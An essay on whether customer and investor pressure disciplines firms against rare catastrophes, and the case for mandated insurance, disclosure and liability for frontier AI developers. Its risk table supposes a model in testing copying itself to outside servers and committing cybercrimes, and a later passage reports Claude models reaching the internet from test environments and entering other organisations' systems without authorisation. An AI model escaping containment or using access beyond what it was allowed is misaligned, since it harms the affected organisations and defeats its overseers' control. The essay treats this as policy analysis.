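# Market discipline of rare catastrophic failures and the case for mandated insurance, disclosure and liability terms for AI developers

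## Market discipline, rare catastrophes and mandated terms

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, investors, lenders, staff and business partners put on a firm to be careful, without a legal command. A firm whose product injures people can expect to lose sales, which gives it a reason to prevent the injuries. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its market share fell from 35% to 5%, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) recount in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. The share recovered to 24% after the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, switched to tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free Tylenol.

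Buyers could react to the Tylenol deaths because the deaths had happened and the news had spread. It is much less clear how the same pressure works on a very unlikely, very large failure that most firms and customers will never have experienced. The question now matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that roughly five to eight companies are large enough to count as "large frontier developers" under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risk.

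### Who applies the pressure

Customers apply market discipline by buying elsewhere or paying less. Shareholders sell, which lowers the share price and can lead to managers losing their jobs. Lenders charge more or refuse to renew a loan, staff leave or ask for higher pay, and suppliers and distributors insist on stricter terms. The literature on banks gives much the same list. For example, *A Primer on Market Discipline and Governance of Financial Institutions* (2012) includes capital, product and labour markets among the sources of discipline.

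Several of these reactions also follow ordinary corporate scandals. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, studied data breaches and 2,700 other events that damaged a firm's reputation. Share prices fell by 1–1.5% around both kinds of event. Brands weakened after breaches, and customers left at a higher rate after the other events. Where a breach exposed employees' records, firms raised pay by up to $1,200 a worker. Firms also tightened their computer security, which counts as care, meaning whatever a firm spends or gives up to make a failure less likely or less harmful. But market pressure also leads firms to spend on their image, which does not count as care. The firms gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years.

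Pressure from investors and lenders has to work in two steps, which Bliss and Flannery (2001) separate in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*. The first is monitoring, in which investors notice a change in a firm's condition and its share and bond prices move accordingly. The second is influence, in which managers respond to the price change by correcting the problem. Earlier research had found good evidence of monitoring. To test influence, Bliss and Flannery used data from 1986 to 1998 on 107 companies that owned US banks, and found no consistent response by managers to a bad quarter for the firm's shares or bonds. This is weaker evidence against market discipline than it looks, since bank supervisors may have stepped in before investors needed to, and investors clearly can force a firm to act in a crisis. But it does mean that a falling share price doesn't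 prove anyone inside the firm has become more careful.

Shareholders are also willing to take risks that lenders dislike. A shareholder collects the gains from a risky strategy and can lose no more than the value of the shares, while a lender gets at most the agreed interest and may lose the loan. When a strategy earns a good profit in most years but carries a small chance of ruin, pressure from shareholders may lead a company to take too much risk.

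Both steps depend on information available outside the firm. Most of this information about AI comes from the developers themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story from November 2026 carried by Boston 25 News. The story reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated how fast its development was accelerating.

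### Liability and regulation

The law puts two other kinds of pressure on firms. Liability applies after someone is harmed, when the victim sues and a court may order the firm to pay damages. Through regulation, an authority tells the firm in advance what to do and can punish it for disobeying even if nobody has been harmed.

Liability comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard set by the court. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that in a simple model both rules lead the firm to take the right amount of care. But a court applying negligence needs much more information, because it has to know how much each precaution would have reduced the risk. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, the court would be close to guessing. Under negligence,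 a careful firm can also expand a dangerous activity too far, because it pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care.

Regulation and liability are both incomplete. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators know too little about the risk, and liability falls short because victims may not sue and injurers may be unable to pay. Polinsky and Shavell also warn against adding legal pressure without checking what it contributes. They argue that lawsuits add little safety where customers and regulators already keep a product safe, and that the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Their argument is about widely sold products such as cars and drugs, whose dangers soon attract attention. It applies poorly to dangers that have not yet become apparent.

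In practice the pressures overlap. When a firm's shares fall after an accident, part of the fall reflects the fines and damages investors expect. Only the part that reflects worse business prospects, called the reputational penalty, is strictly market discipline.

### Tail risk and the four kinds of accident

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. A product that causes 40,000 injuries a year, at $100,000 each, causes an average loss of $4 billion a year. So does a product with a 1% chance each year of causing a $400 billion disaster. The maker of the first product sees that cost in its accounts every year, and its customers and insurers see it too, but the maker of the second sees no loss in 99 years out of 100.

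Here, a catastrophic failure is a rare, sudden failure that does at least hundreds of millions of dollars in total harm or kills many people. Legal thresholds vary. California's SB 53, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

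Accidents differ in size and frequency, and in whether they harm third parties, meaning people who neither bought nor used the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) combines these distinctions in a four-cell table, where "large" means more than $100 million. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insurance, though the table does not depend on that interest. The examples below follow Trout's.

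| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent and small** | A power tool without a safety feature injures its user. *AI:* a user follows a model's bad advice and suffers minor harm. | A waste plant regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. *AI:* a model reproduces somebody else's copyrighted work. |
| **Rare and large** | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. *AI:* a coding agent bought from another firm puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. | A nuclear reactor melts down. *AI:* a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. |

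The columns matter because market discipline works mainly through people who deal with the firm. In Polinsky and Shavell's illustration, a pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison the people who eat them, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. The rows matter because people learn about accidents from experience, and they have little experience of rare ones. Market discipline should therefore be strongest in the top left cell and weakest in the bottom right, which is where much of the worry about frontier AI falls. Milder events of that type have already occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

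The boundaries are less clear than a table suggests. A plane crash can kill people on the ground as well as passengers, and a platform that goes down also takes down many businesses that never chose the coding agent. Trout also leaves out deliberate attacks and misuse, whereas SB 53 covers models that give expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. In such cases someone else intends the harm, and the developer's failure is not preventing it.

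### The care decision

In the usual account, which Shavell sets out, a firm should choose the level of care that minimizes the sum of its spending on care and the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Spending more on care lowers the expected harm, and the total is smallest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

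For a single safety measure this becomes a simple test. Let the measure cost *c* a year and lower the yearly probability of failure from *p₀* to *p₁*. Let *H* be the total harm if the failure happens, to everybody, and *L* the firm's own loss, including damages, fines, repairs and lost business. Society should want the measure if

(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H* > *c*

and a firm that looks only to its own interest will buy it if

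(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *c*.

The two tests agree when *L* equals *H*. Well-informed customers can make *L* equal *H* without any law. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that saves the user $100 in expected accident losses. A buyer who understands the danger will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer fits it.

In an invented example, a frontier developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $400 billion disaster, which would cost the developer itself $40 billion. A safety measure would halve that chance to 0.5%. The measure is worth $2 billion a year to society (0.5% of $400 billion) but only $200 million a year to the developer (0.5% of $40 billion). If it costs $1 billion a year, the developer will turn it down, and society will be worse off by an average of $1 billion a year. The developer would also turn it down at any other cost between $200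 million and $2 billion a year, even though society would benefit from it.

Rarity by itself does not create this gap. The fall in probability is the same in both tests, so a firm that bears a tenth of the harm will pay a tenth of what the measure is worth, however often the failure happens. Rare and large failures cause trouble for other reasons. *H* can grow without limit, while *L* cannot grow much beyond what the firm owns. A firm that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. In addition, nobody knows *p₀*. If the developer's managers believe that the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 1%, they will value halving it at only $20 million a year.

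*L* can also be too high. When frightened customers move to an equally good rival, the firm loses their business but society loses very little, so a firm that fears this enough may spend more on care than the harm justifies. Such overspending is more plausible for contaminated food than for a disaster that costs outsiders ten times what it costs the firm.

### Three kinds of mandated term

Firms can promise to take care without being legally bound to do so. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating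 ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the government's terms to the industry similarly. A company that later dropped its auditor would break no law, so compliance depends largely on firms' concern for their reputations, which is a form of market discipline.

A mandated tail-risk term is a legal requirement that covers a rare, large loss and that the parties cannot waive. The law can require a firm to insure against the loss, disclose the risk of it, or remain liable for it. Each requirement affects a different part of the firm's decision about how much care to take.

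Insurance is already compulsory in some areas, and Shavell (2005) cites rules for drivers, hazardous waste and construction. Insurance replaces a possible loss with an annual premium. If an insurer covered the whole $400 billion and charged exactly the average annual loss, the developer's premium would be $4 billion a year, or $2 billion with the safety measure in place. The $2 billion saving equals the measure's value to society. This works only if the insurer can observe whether the developer has adopted the measure and adjusts the premium accordingly. If it cannot, insurance gives the developer less reason to be careful, because someone else bears the loss (moral hazard). Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that pricing a risk can also lead developers and outsiders to assess it more accurately.

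Compulsory disclosure does not change the firm's legal costs but tries to make customers and investors react sooner and more strongly. SB 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. In the running example, every additional $1 billion that the developer expects to lose adds $5 million a year to what it will pay for the safety measure, so disclosure would have to provoke an enormous reaction to close the gap by itself. SB 53's coverage is also limited, because it counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in a post covered by IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer. A developer with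 one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under the law, but it does not have to publish risk assessments for its models below the threshold.

The remaining option is liability that no contract can remove. A developer's terms of sale may limit what a business customer can claim, and a mandatory rule would void such limits for rare large losses. If these limits are what keep the developer's own loss at $40 billion, voiding them brings *L* closer to *H*. But if $40 billion is all the developer has, voiding them changes nothing, and the victims go unpaid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market, discusses strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, modeled on nuclear power, and a residual rule under which the rest of the industry would pay what a bankrupt developer could not. The residual rule would compensate victims when a developer's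 money runs out, and it would give each developer a financial stake in how careful the others are.

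## How lost customers and falling share prices make firms careful

Where no law makes a firm pay for a failure, its main reason to be careful is the business it would lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reason is strong enough. They assumed that no court would enforce a firm's promises and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake, so firms in their model behave well only in the hope of future sales.

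### When keeping a promise pays

In the model, a firm sells a product whose quality buyers cannot check before they buy, apart from some obvious minimum. The firm promises high quality and charges a high price for it. It can keep the promise or secretly sell the minimum quality at that price. Buyers talk to each other, so the firm can cheat for only one period, say a year. After that, nobody will pay it more than the minimum-quality price.

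Let *π* be the yearly profit from keeping the promise, *G* the profit from one year of cheating, and *r* the interest rate. The firm keeps its promise if

*π* / *r* > *G* / (1 + *r*)

The left side is today's value of earning *π* every year forever. The right side is today's value of the profit from cheating, which arrives at the end of the year. At an interest rate of 5%, the firm stays honest as long as a year of cheating earns less than 21 times as much as a year of honesty.

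A firm can pass this test only if *π* is above zero. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, the firm has no future profit to lose and will always cheat. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality, so nobody supplies it. Klein and Leffler's main result is that buyers have to pay a premium, a price well above the costs the firm could recover by closing down. The premium works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

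The result also explains why advertising can reassure buyers even when it contains no information. High price premiums attract new firms, which compete by spending on brand names and other conspicuous assets that would be worthless if their customers left. A firm that has spent heavily on such assets has more to lose from cheating.

The model favors market discipline by assuming that every buyer learns of the cheating within a year. Klein and Leffler note that the premium would have to be higher if news spread imperfectly or buyers forgot. Market discipline is harder to maintain for rare disasters, because buyers may see no sign that the firm cut a corner until the disaster happens. Suppose that in the running example the developer's whole $40 billion loss would come from departing customers. If those customers would find out within a year that the developer had skipped the $1 billion safety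 measure, and would then leave, the developer would lose $40 billion to save $1 billion. If they would find out only through a disaster, the measure is again worth just $200 million a year to the developer, so the developer will skip it.

### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell's case against lawsuits over popular products rests on the same mechanism. They begin by claiming that buyers punish products they believe to be dangerous. Sales of Odwalla's natural juices fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's US car sales fell by 69% between 1985 and 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Buyers also reward safety. Volvo can charge more for its cars because of their safety record, and Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting its planes with parachutes.

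The argument also depends on buyers being reasonably well informed, since they can only react to what they know. Polinsky and Shavell think they are, at least about popular products. A defect in a common drug or car could hurt tens of thousands of people, so journalists have good reason to report it and regulators to prioritize it. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the ten largest US newspapers published 2,800 articles on product safety in 2009. Regulators also protect buyers through detailed rules for cars, medicines, aircraft and household goods.

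Liability can only add safety that these two forces have not already produced, and Polinsky and Shavell argue that it adds little. They found no statistical evidence in studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that liability had made any of the three safer. They also cite the law professor George Priest, who found no visible effect on accident rates when product lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. Priest's statistics included many accidents unrelated to product defects, which could have hidden a small improvement. A small or undetectable gain in safety does not justify the system's heavy legal costs.

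Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that Polinsky and Shavell hold liability to a much stricter standard than markets, requiring statistical studies to show that liability works but accepting a handful of stories about falling sales as proof that markets do. They point out that two earlier reviews of the same studies reached no firm conclusion either way. Even the car study that Polinsky and Shavell rely on concluded that liability had contributed to most of the safety improvements it examined, and had sometimes made them happen sooner. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products to generalize from, because aircraft makers have to prevent crashes to have a working product at all, and biology leaves vaccine makers few alternative designs.

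Some of the examples of lost sales are also weak evidence. Goldberg and Zipursky observe that the Tylenol deaths came from criminal tampering, and not obviously from a failure by the manufacturer. Audi's sales collapsed, but a US government study later blamed the drivers. Buyers evidently react to frightening news, but they may punish a firm for a fault it did not commit.

Two further objections matter more for rare disasters. The first is that markets react late. Goldberg and Zipursky cite defective Firestone tyres, which probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. A late reaction to bad tyres at least protects the next driver, but a single enormous disaster may do all of its harm before any customer leaves. The second objection is that lawsuits, news and regulation reinforce each other. Lawyers uncover documents, journalists report them and regulators open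 investigations, so the market discipline we observe today depends partly on the lawsuits that Polinsky and Shavell would remove. They concede that lawsuits can have this effect, but do not try to measure it.

The evidence does not settle who is right about products such as cars and toasters, but the two sides disagree less about catastrophic failures than they appear to. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react less when harm is infrequent, hard to trace or slow to appear, and that liability is easier to justify when a firm injures strangers rather than customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill.

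### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to find out how much money a firm lost and how much of the loss came from fines and repairs, since a fall in sales shows neither. These studies compare the firm's share price after some news with an estimate of what the price would have been without it.

The researcher first looks at how the firm's shares normally move with the whole market, typically over the previous year. If *R* is the return on the shares on a given day and *R*ₘ the return on the market, then

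abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

where *α* and *β* come from the earlier data. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news, converts them into money and subtracts the direct costs, such as fines, compensation and repairs. What remains is the reputational penalty.

For example, take a firm worth $100 billion whose shares usually rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1% (*β* = 1.2, *α* = 0). On the day of an accident, the market rises by 1% and the firm's shares fall by 5%. The abnormal return is −6.2%, or a loss of $6.2 billion. If investors expect the accident to cost the firm $4 billion in fines, damages and repairs, the reputational penalty is the remaining $2.2 billion.

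Subtracting the direct costs is the weakest step. Researchers can't observe the costs that investors expected, so they usually use the amounts that the firm eventually paid. If they overlook a cost, such as lawyers' fees or stricter regulation, they miscount it as damage to reputation. *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) raises the deeper problem that legal and reputational penalties are not independent. Observers judge a wrongdoer partly by the legal penalty it was risking. A firm that breaks a rule despite a heavy expected fine looks worse than one that breaks a rule nobody enforces, so a tougher law may increase the reputational penalty too.

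### Crashes, recalls and explosions

Air crashes are a good place to look for market discipline because most of the victims are customers and the accidents are widely reported. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied serious US airline accidents between 1960 and 1985. The airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on the first day of trading after the accident, much less than the accident's total cost to society. They found little or no fall in passenger demand before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

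An average over all crashes can hide a sharper reaction to those that were the airline's fault, so Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated these crashes from the rest. Only the airlines at fault suffered a clear fall in their share price. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the remainder to damage to the airline's reputation. If investors can tell fault from bad luck, market discipline rewards care. But they need a credible investigation to do so, and in aviation a public authority carries it out.

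The evidence on recalls is well known but shaky. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Defect Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost far more than the direct cost of a recall, and that competitors' shares also fell. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected errors in the data, and found little evidence that these recalls hurt shareholders.

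Explosions at chemical plants are closer to the disasters at issue here. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over two days. Losses were larger after worse accidents, with each death associated with a further loss of $164 million and a toxic release with a loss of $1 billion. These figures include everything shareholders lost, such as wrecked equipment, lost production and expected lawsuits. Accidents that kill more people also tend to damage the plant more, so the $164 million is not the value investors put on a life. The study does not show whether lost customers contributed to the losses.

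### Who the firm harmed

The reputational penalty depends heavily on whether the victims do business with the firm. Pollution is a good test of this because it mostly harms people who don't.

Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, gathered 283 cases from 1980 to 1991 in which listed US companies were accused of breaking environmental laws or settled such accusations. Shares fell by an average of 1.58% when the first press report contained an allegation and by 1.92% when it announced charges or a lawsuit. To isolate the effect of reputation, they used the cases, at most 35, where they also knew the final legal cost. In these cases, the legal cost averaged 1.70% of the company's value and the share price fell by an average of 1.55%, so legal costs accounted for the whole loss and left none to attribute to reputation.

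Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reached the same conclusion with later data. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the paper, the sample had grown to 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall in share value, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data, even though companies had come under more pressure to look green.

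Fraud against customers and business partners has very different consequences. Karpoff and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Karpoff and Lott, which attributed over 90% of the losses of firms caught in such frauds to damaged reputations. This is probably because, as in the pizza parlour example, customers leave a firm that has hurt them but usually not one that has hurt somebody else.

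Comparing both kinds of victim within one study is useful because pollution and fraud differ in many other ways. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) does this using UK enforcement cases. Between 2001 and 2011, UK regulators followed the unusual practice of generally keeping investigations of financial misconduct secret until they reached a decision, then announcing the offence and the penalty together. Investors in the UK also rarely sue over such offences, so the market learned nearly everything about the legal costs from the announcement. From 341 enforcement cases, Armour and colleagues kept 40 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries and had no earlier leaks or other confounding news.

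In 26 of these cases the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable financial products. Its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation came to about 0.3% of the firm's value, which leaves a reputational penalty of about 2.3%. In the other 14 cases the harm fell on outsiders, for instance because a bank had weak controls against money laundering. Shares in those cases rose by 0.24%, which is not statistically different from zero. Fines do not explain the contrast, because they were larger, relative to the firm's value, in the cases that harmed outsiders. Over all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

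Fourteen cases is a small sample, and none was a disaster. When Armour and colleagues added back excluded cases, the contrast remained in the same direction but became noisier. In their largest sample, of 80 cases, the fall after wrongs to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was significant on only one of two statistical tests. Still, the results agree with those from the much larger pollution samples and with the theory. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much heavier penalties for wrongs to outsiders than for wrongs to customers and investors.

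The evidence is thinnest for catastrophes. Customers who would ignore a leaking pipe might abandon a company that had killed thousands of people, either from disgust or because they inferred that it was incompetent. We can't tell from the pollution studies whether they would. Karpoff and colleagues removed five extreme cases from one of their main comparisons because the legal costs were so far out of line with the rest. One of the five was the 1984 gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Removing it was reasonable for a study of typical violations, but the comparison therefore doesn't cover the worst ones.

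If the pattern does extend to catastrophes, most of the developer's own $40 billion loss in the running example would have to come from damages, fines and repairs, because most of the $400 billion would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Weakening the legal penalties would then reduce the developer's reason to be careful almost one for one, because the loss of customers would not make up the difference.

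### Three large failures

The share prices below, taken from individual disasters, are a rougher measure than event studies because they are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. But they show what happened over years instead of days.

| | Deepwater Horizon (BP) | 737 MAX (Boeing) | Falcon outage (CrowdStrike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | In April 2010 a blowout on a drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. | In July 2024 a faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. |
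| **Fall in share price** | 55% in just over two months | 11% in two trading days after the second crash, and 23% by the end of 2019 | 11% on the first day, and more than a third in about two weeks |
| **Cost to the firm** | About $65 billion before tax | More than $18 billion, by Boeing's estimate in January 2020 | $34 million in the quarter to October 2024, plus concessions to customers |
| **Recovery** | Still below the pre-spill price ten years later | Less than half the March 2019 peak five years later | Above the pre-outage price by early 2025 |

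BP's loss fits the pollution studies fairly well, even though it was enormous and most of the victims were outsiders, because investors were mostly forecasting a legal and clean-up bill. By the end of 2010 the shares had recovered to about 27% below their old price, a loss of roughly $50 billion, and BP had recorded a charge of $41 billion for the spill. Drivers punished BP only mildly. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that BP's US petrol stations sold about 4% less fuel in the month after the spill. BP's prices suffered less where it had advertised its green credentials more heavily beforehand. This counts somewhat against the theory that brand spending gives a firm a reason to behave well, since here the spending partly protected BP from the consequences of behaving badly.

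Boeing's case is more troubling, because investors had a warning and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The shares fell by about 7% on the day of the first crash but reached a record high four months later, while the flight-control software that had pushed the plane's nose down was still in service. After that crash, the US aviation regulator had privately estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Investors and airlines did not have that estimate. The penalty became severe only after the second crash, in March 2019, which killed 157 people. By the end of the year Boeing had lost about $54 billion in market value, three times its own estimate of the direct cost. One would expect a loss beyond the direct cost when a firm has let down its customers, here the airlines, although some of the excess surely reflected fear that the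 direct cost would grow.

It is hard to tell what the penalty achieved. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that four bolts were missing. Boeing's later share price also reflects both the crashes and the pandemic, which emptied airlines' planes in 2020. Airlines could not easily switch manufacturers, because Boeing has only one large rival, Airbus, and a buyer who switches may wait years for a delivery.

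CrowdStrike's customers did have alternatives, and they bore most of the damage themselves. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The evidence from UK finance suggests that market discipline should be strongest in such a case. Investors seemed to expect this at first, and CrowdStrike's share price fell, though a general fall in technology shares in early August 2024 exaggerated the drop. But the company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the following quarter, and the shares soon recovered. Changing security software across thousands of machines is expensive, and CrowdStrike had admitted the mistake and offered customers extra products. Customers may also have judged, sensibly, that a firm that had just made this mistake was unlikely to repeat it. Even if staying was right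 for them, it can leave the firm with a loss far smaller than the harm it caused.

### Disasters that never happened

Event studies cover only disasters that happened, so they miss those that firms prevented because they feared the penalty. This is their most serious limitation as a test of market discipline. If ninety-five of a hundred firms took great care because they feared losing customers, researchers would see accidents mainly at the other five, which may have had unusually little to lose. The measured penalties would then be small, and market discipline would look weak even though it had made ninety-five firms careful.

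A large market penalty shows that failure is expensive, but not that managers thought about it beforehand or changed anything because of it. Share price falls can also understate the cost of a bad reputation, because prices respond only to surprises. If investors already regarded a company as accident-prone, an accident will move its shares less, even though its reputation has been costing it money for years.

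Researchers can study prevention more directly by asking the people who make the decisions. George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large manufacturers for a 1983 study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite against Polinsky and Shavell. They found that product liability influenced product design more than either regulation or concern for reputation did, although the executives were often unsure what the courts wanted from them. Interviews may overstate the influence of liability, since an executive may recall a lawsuit more easily than a vague worry about customers. But these firms sold ordinary products to people who could take their business elsewhere, and concern for reputation ought to matter most in that setting.

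## Why a clean record says little about rare failures

Customers and investors can reward careful firms only if they can tell which firms are careful. For most products they judge by the firm's record, because a careless restaurant or airline soon collects more complaints than a careful one. But a firm that might cause a disaster once a century usually has no disasters on its record, whether or not it is careful.

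### What an observer learns from a year without disaster

In the running example, the developer's yearly chance of disaster is 1% without the safety measure and 0.5% with it. Suppose an investor doesn't know whether the developer has adopted the measure and starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the developer has adopted it after *n* years without a disaster:

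0.995ⁿ / (0.995ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

After ten clean years, the probability that the developer has the measure is about 51%. A developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years with the measure and a 90% chance without it, so the investor would probably see a clean record either way. A clean century raises the probability only to 62%, and reaching 95% takes 585 clean years.

The investor might have a more modest aim, such as ruling out a risk of 1% a year or more. If the risk were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* clean years in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 300 years. Six developers could together supply 300 years of experience in 50 years, but only if they all ran similar risks. Each new generation of models also changes the risk, so the early years of the record soon lose most of their value as evidence.

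Investors can learn much more from a firm's record when failures are frequent. Suppose a careless firm's software fails once a month on average and a careful firm's fails half as often. An investor who starts with even odds that a firm is careful or careless, then counts six failures in a year, can be 86% sure that it is careful. A second year with six failures raises that to 98%.

A disaster is much stronger evidence than a clean year, but it doesn't prove carelessness. In the running example, a disaster is twice as likely without the safety measure, so it raises the investor's belief that the developer skipped the measure from 50% to 67%. Unless an investigation finds the cause, there is a one in three chance that the market is punishing a developer that did adopt the measure.

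### The reward for quality that buyers cannot see

Slow learning also weakens the incentive to be careful. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, model a firm whose product is either good or bad. Buyers see neither the quality nor the firm's investment in it, and the price they pay depends on the firm's reputation, which is the probability they assign to the product being good. The formulas here come from the January 2010 version of the paper.

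Quality lasts until a change in technology makes the product obsolete, which happens *λ* times a year on average. The new product is good if the firm is investing at that moment and bad if it isn't. The firm therefore invests if

*λ* × Δ > *c*

where *c* is the yearly cost of investing and Δ is how much more the firm is worth with a good product than with a bad one, at the same reputation. A good product brings in no extra money today, because buyers can't tell that it is good. It is worth more only because it improves or protects the firm's reputation later.

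The version of the model closest to a disaster assumes that a bad product breaks down *μ* times a year on average, that a good one never does, and that a breakdown reduces the firm's reputation to zero. At an interest rate of *r*, a firm with a perfect reputation then has reason to keep investing only if

*λμ*(1 − *c*) / [*r*(*r* + *λ* + *μ*)] > *c*

with *c* measured as a share of its revenue. When breakdowns are rare, the left side is almost proportional to *μ*, so halving their frequency roughly halves the reward for quality.

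Suppose the interest rate is 5% and technology changes every two years on average. If a bad product breaks down monthly, the firm will spend up to about 91% of its revenue on quality, which is almost exactly the most society should want it to spend. If a bad product's breakdown rate is 1% a year, the limit falls to 15%, and at 0.1% a year it falls to 2%.

This is consistent with the earlier point that rarity alone creates no gap between private and social incentives. In the model, a good product is worth the same to buyers however rarely a bad one breaks down, so the comparison is between many small failures and one rare failure that does the same harm on average. The rare failure has to be much larger, but the firm still can't lose more than its whole reputation.

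The model also implies that when good products sometimes fail, as in the running example, the most trusted firms have little reason to keep investing. They can expect buyers who are almost certain of their quality to put a failure down to bad luck. If a breakdown instead proved that the product was bad, a firm with an excellent reputation would have the most to lose and the strongest reason to invest.

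### Copying a careful firm's record

Profits don't help an investor identify the careful firm either, because skipping a precaution raises profits in every year without a disaster. Fund managers can exploit the same problem. A manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's returns, often for years, as Foster and Young proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), a working paper later published as *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*.

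An unskilled fund manager can appear to beat the market by selling insurance against an unlikely event. Suppose the manager of a $100 fund sells options for $10 that will cost the fund $110 if, say, share prices fall sharply. If the options are fairly priced, the chance of that is 10/110, or about 9%. In most years nothing happens, and the extra 10% return looks like the result of skill. In a bad year the fund loses everything. The manager has a 38.6% chance (1/1.1¹⁰) of going ten years without a collapse, and until one happens the record is identical to that of someone who really can beat the market by 10% a year.

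Delaying the manager's bonus doesn't solve the problem. If the manager of a $100 million fund receives 20% of the excess profit only at the end of ten years, the expected bonus is still $43 million. This figure allows for the 61.4% chance that the fund collapses, and it is high because the fund will have grown so much if it survives.

Investors could instead demand a deposit, say $10 million, that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses. An unskilled manager will probably lose it, so he takes the job only for a fee of more than $15.9 million. But a skilled manager could have earned $15.9 million above the market return by investing the $10 million privately for ten years, so he demands at least that much. Any deposit that keeps out unskilled managers therefore keeps out skilled ones too. Foster and Young conclude that investors need to see how a manager makes money, because they can't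 tell skill from hidden risk by looking at returns alone.

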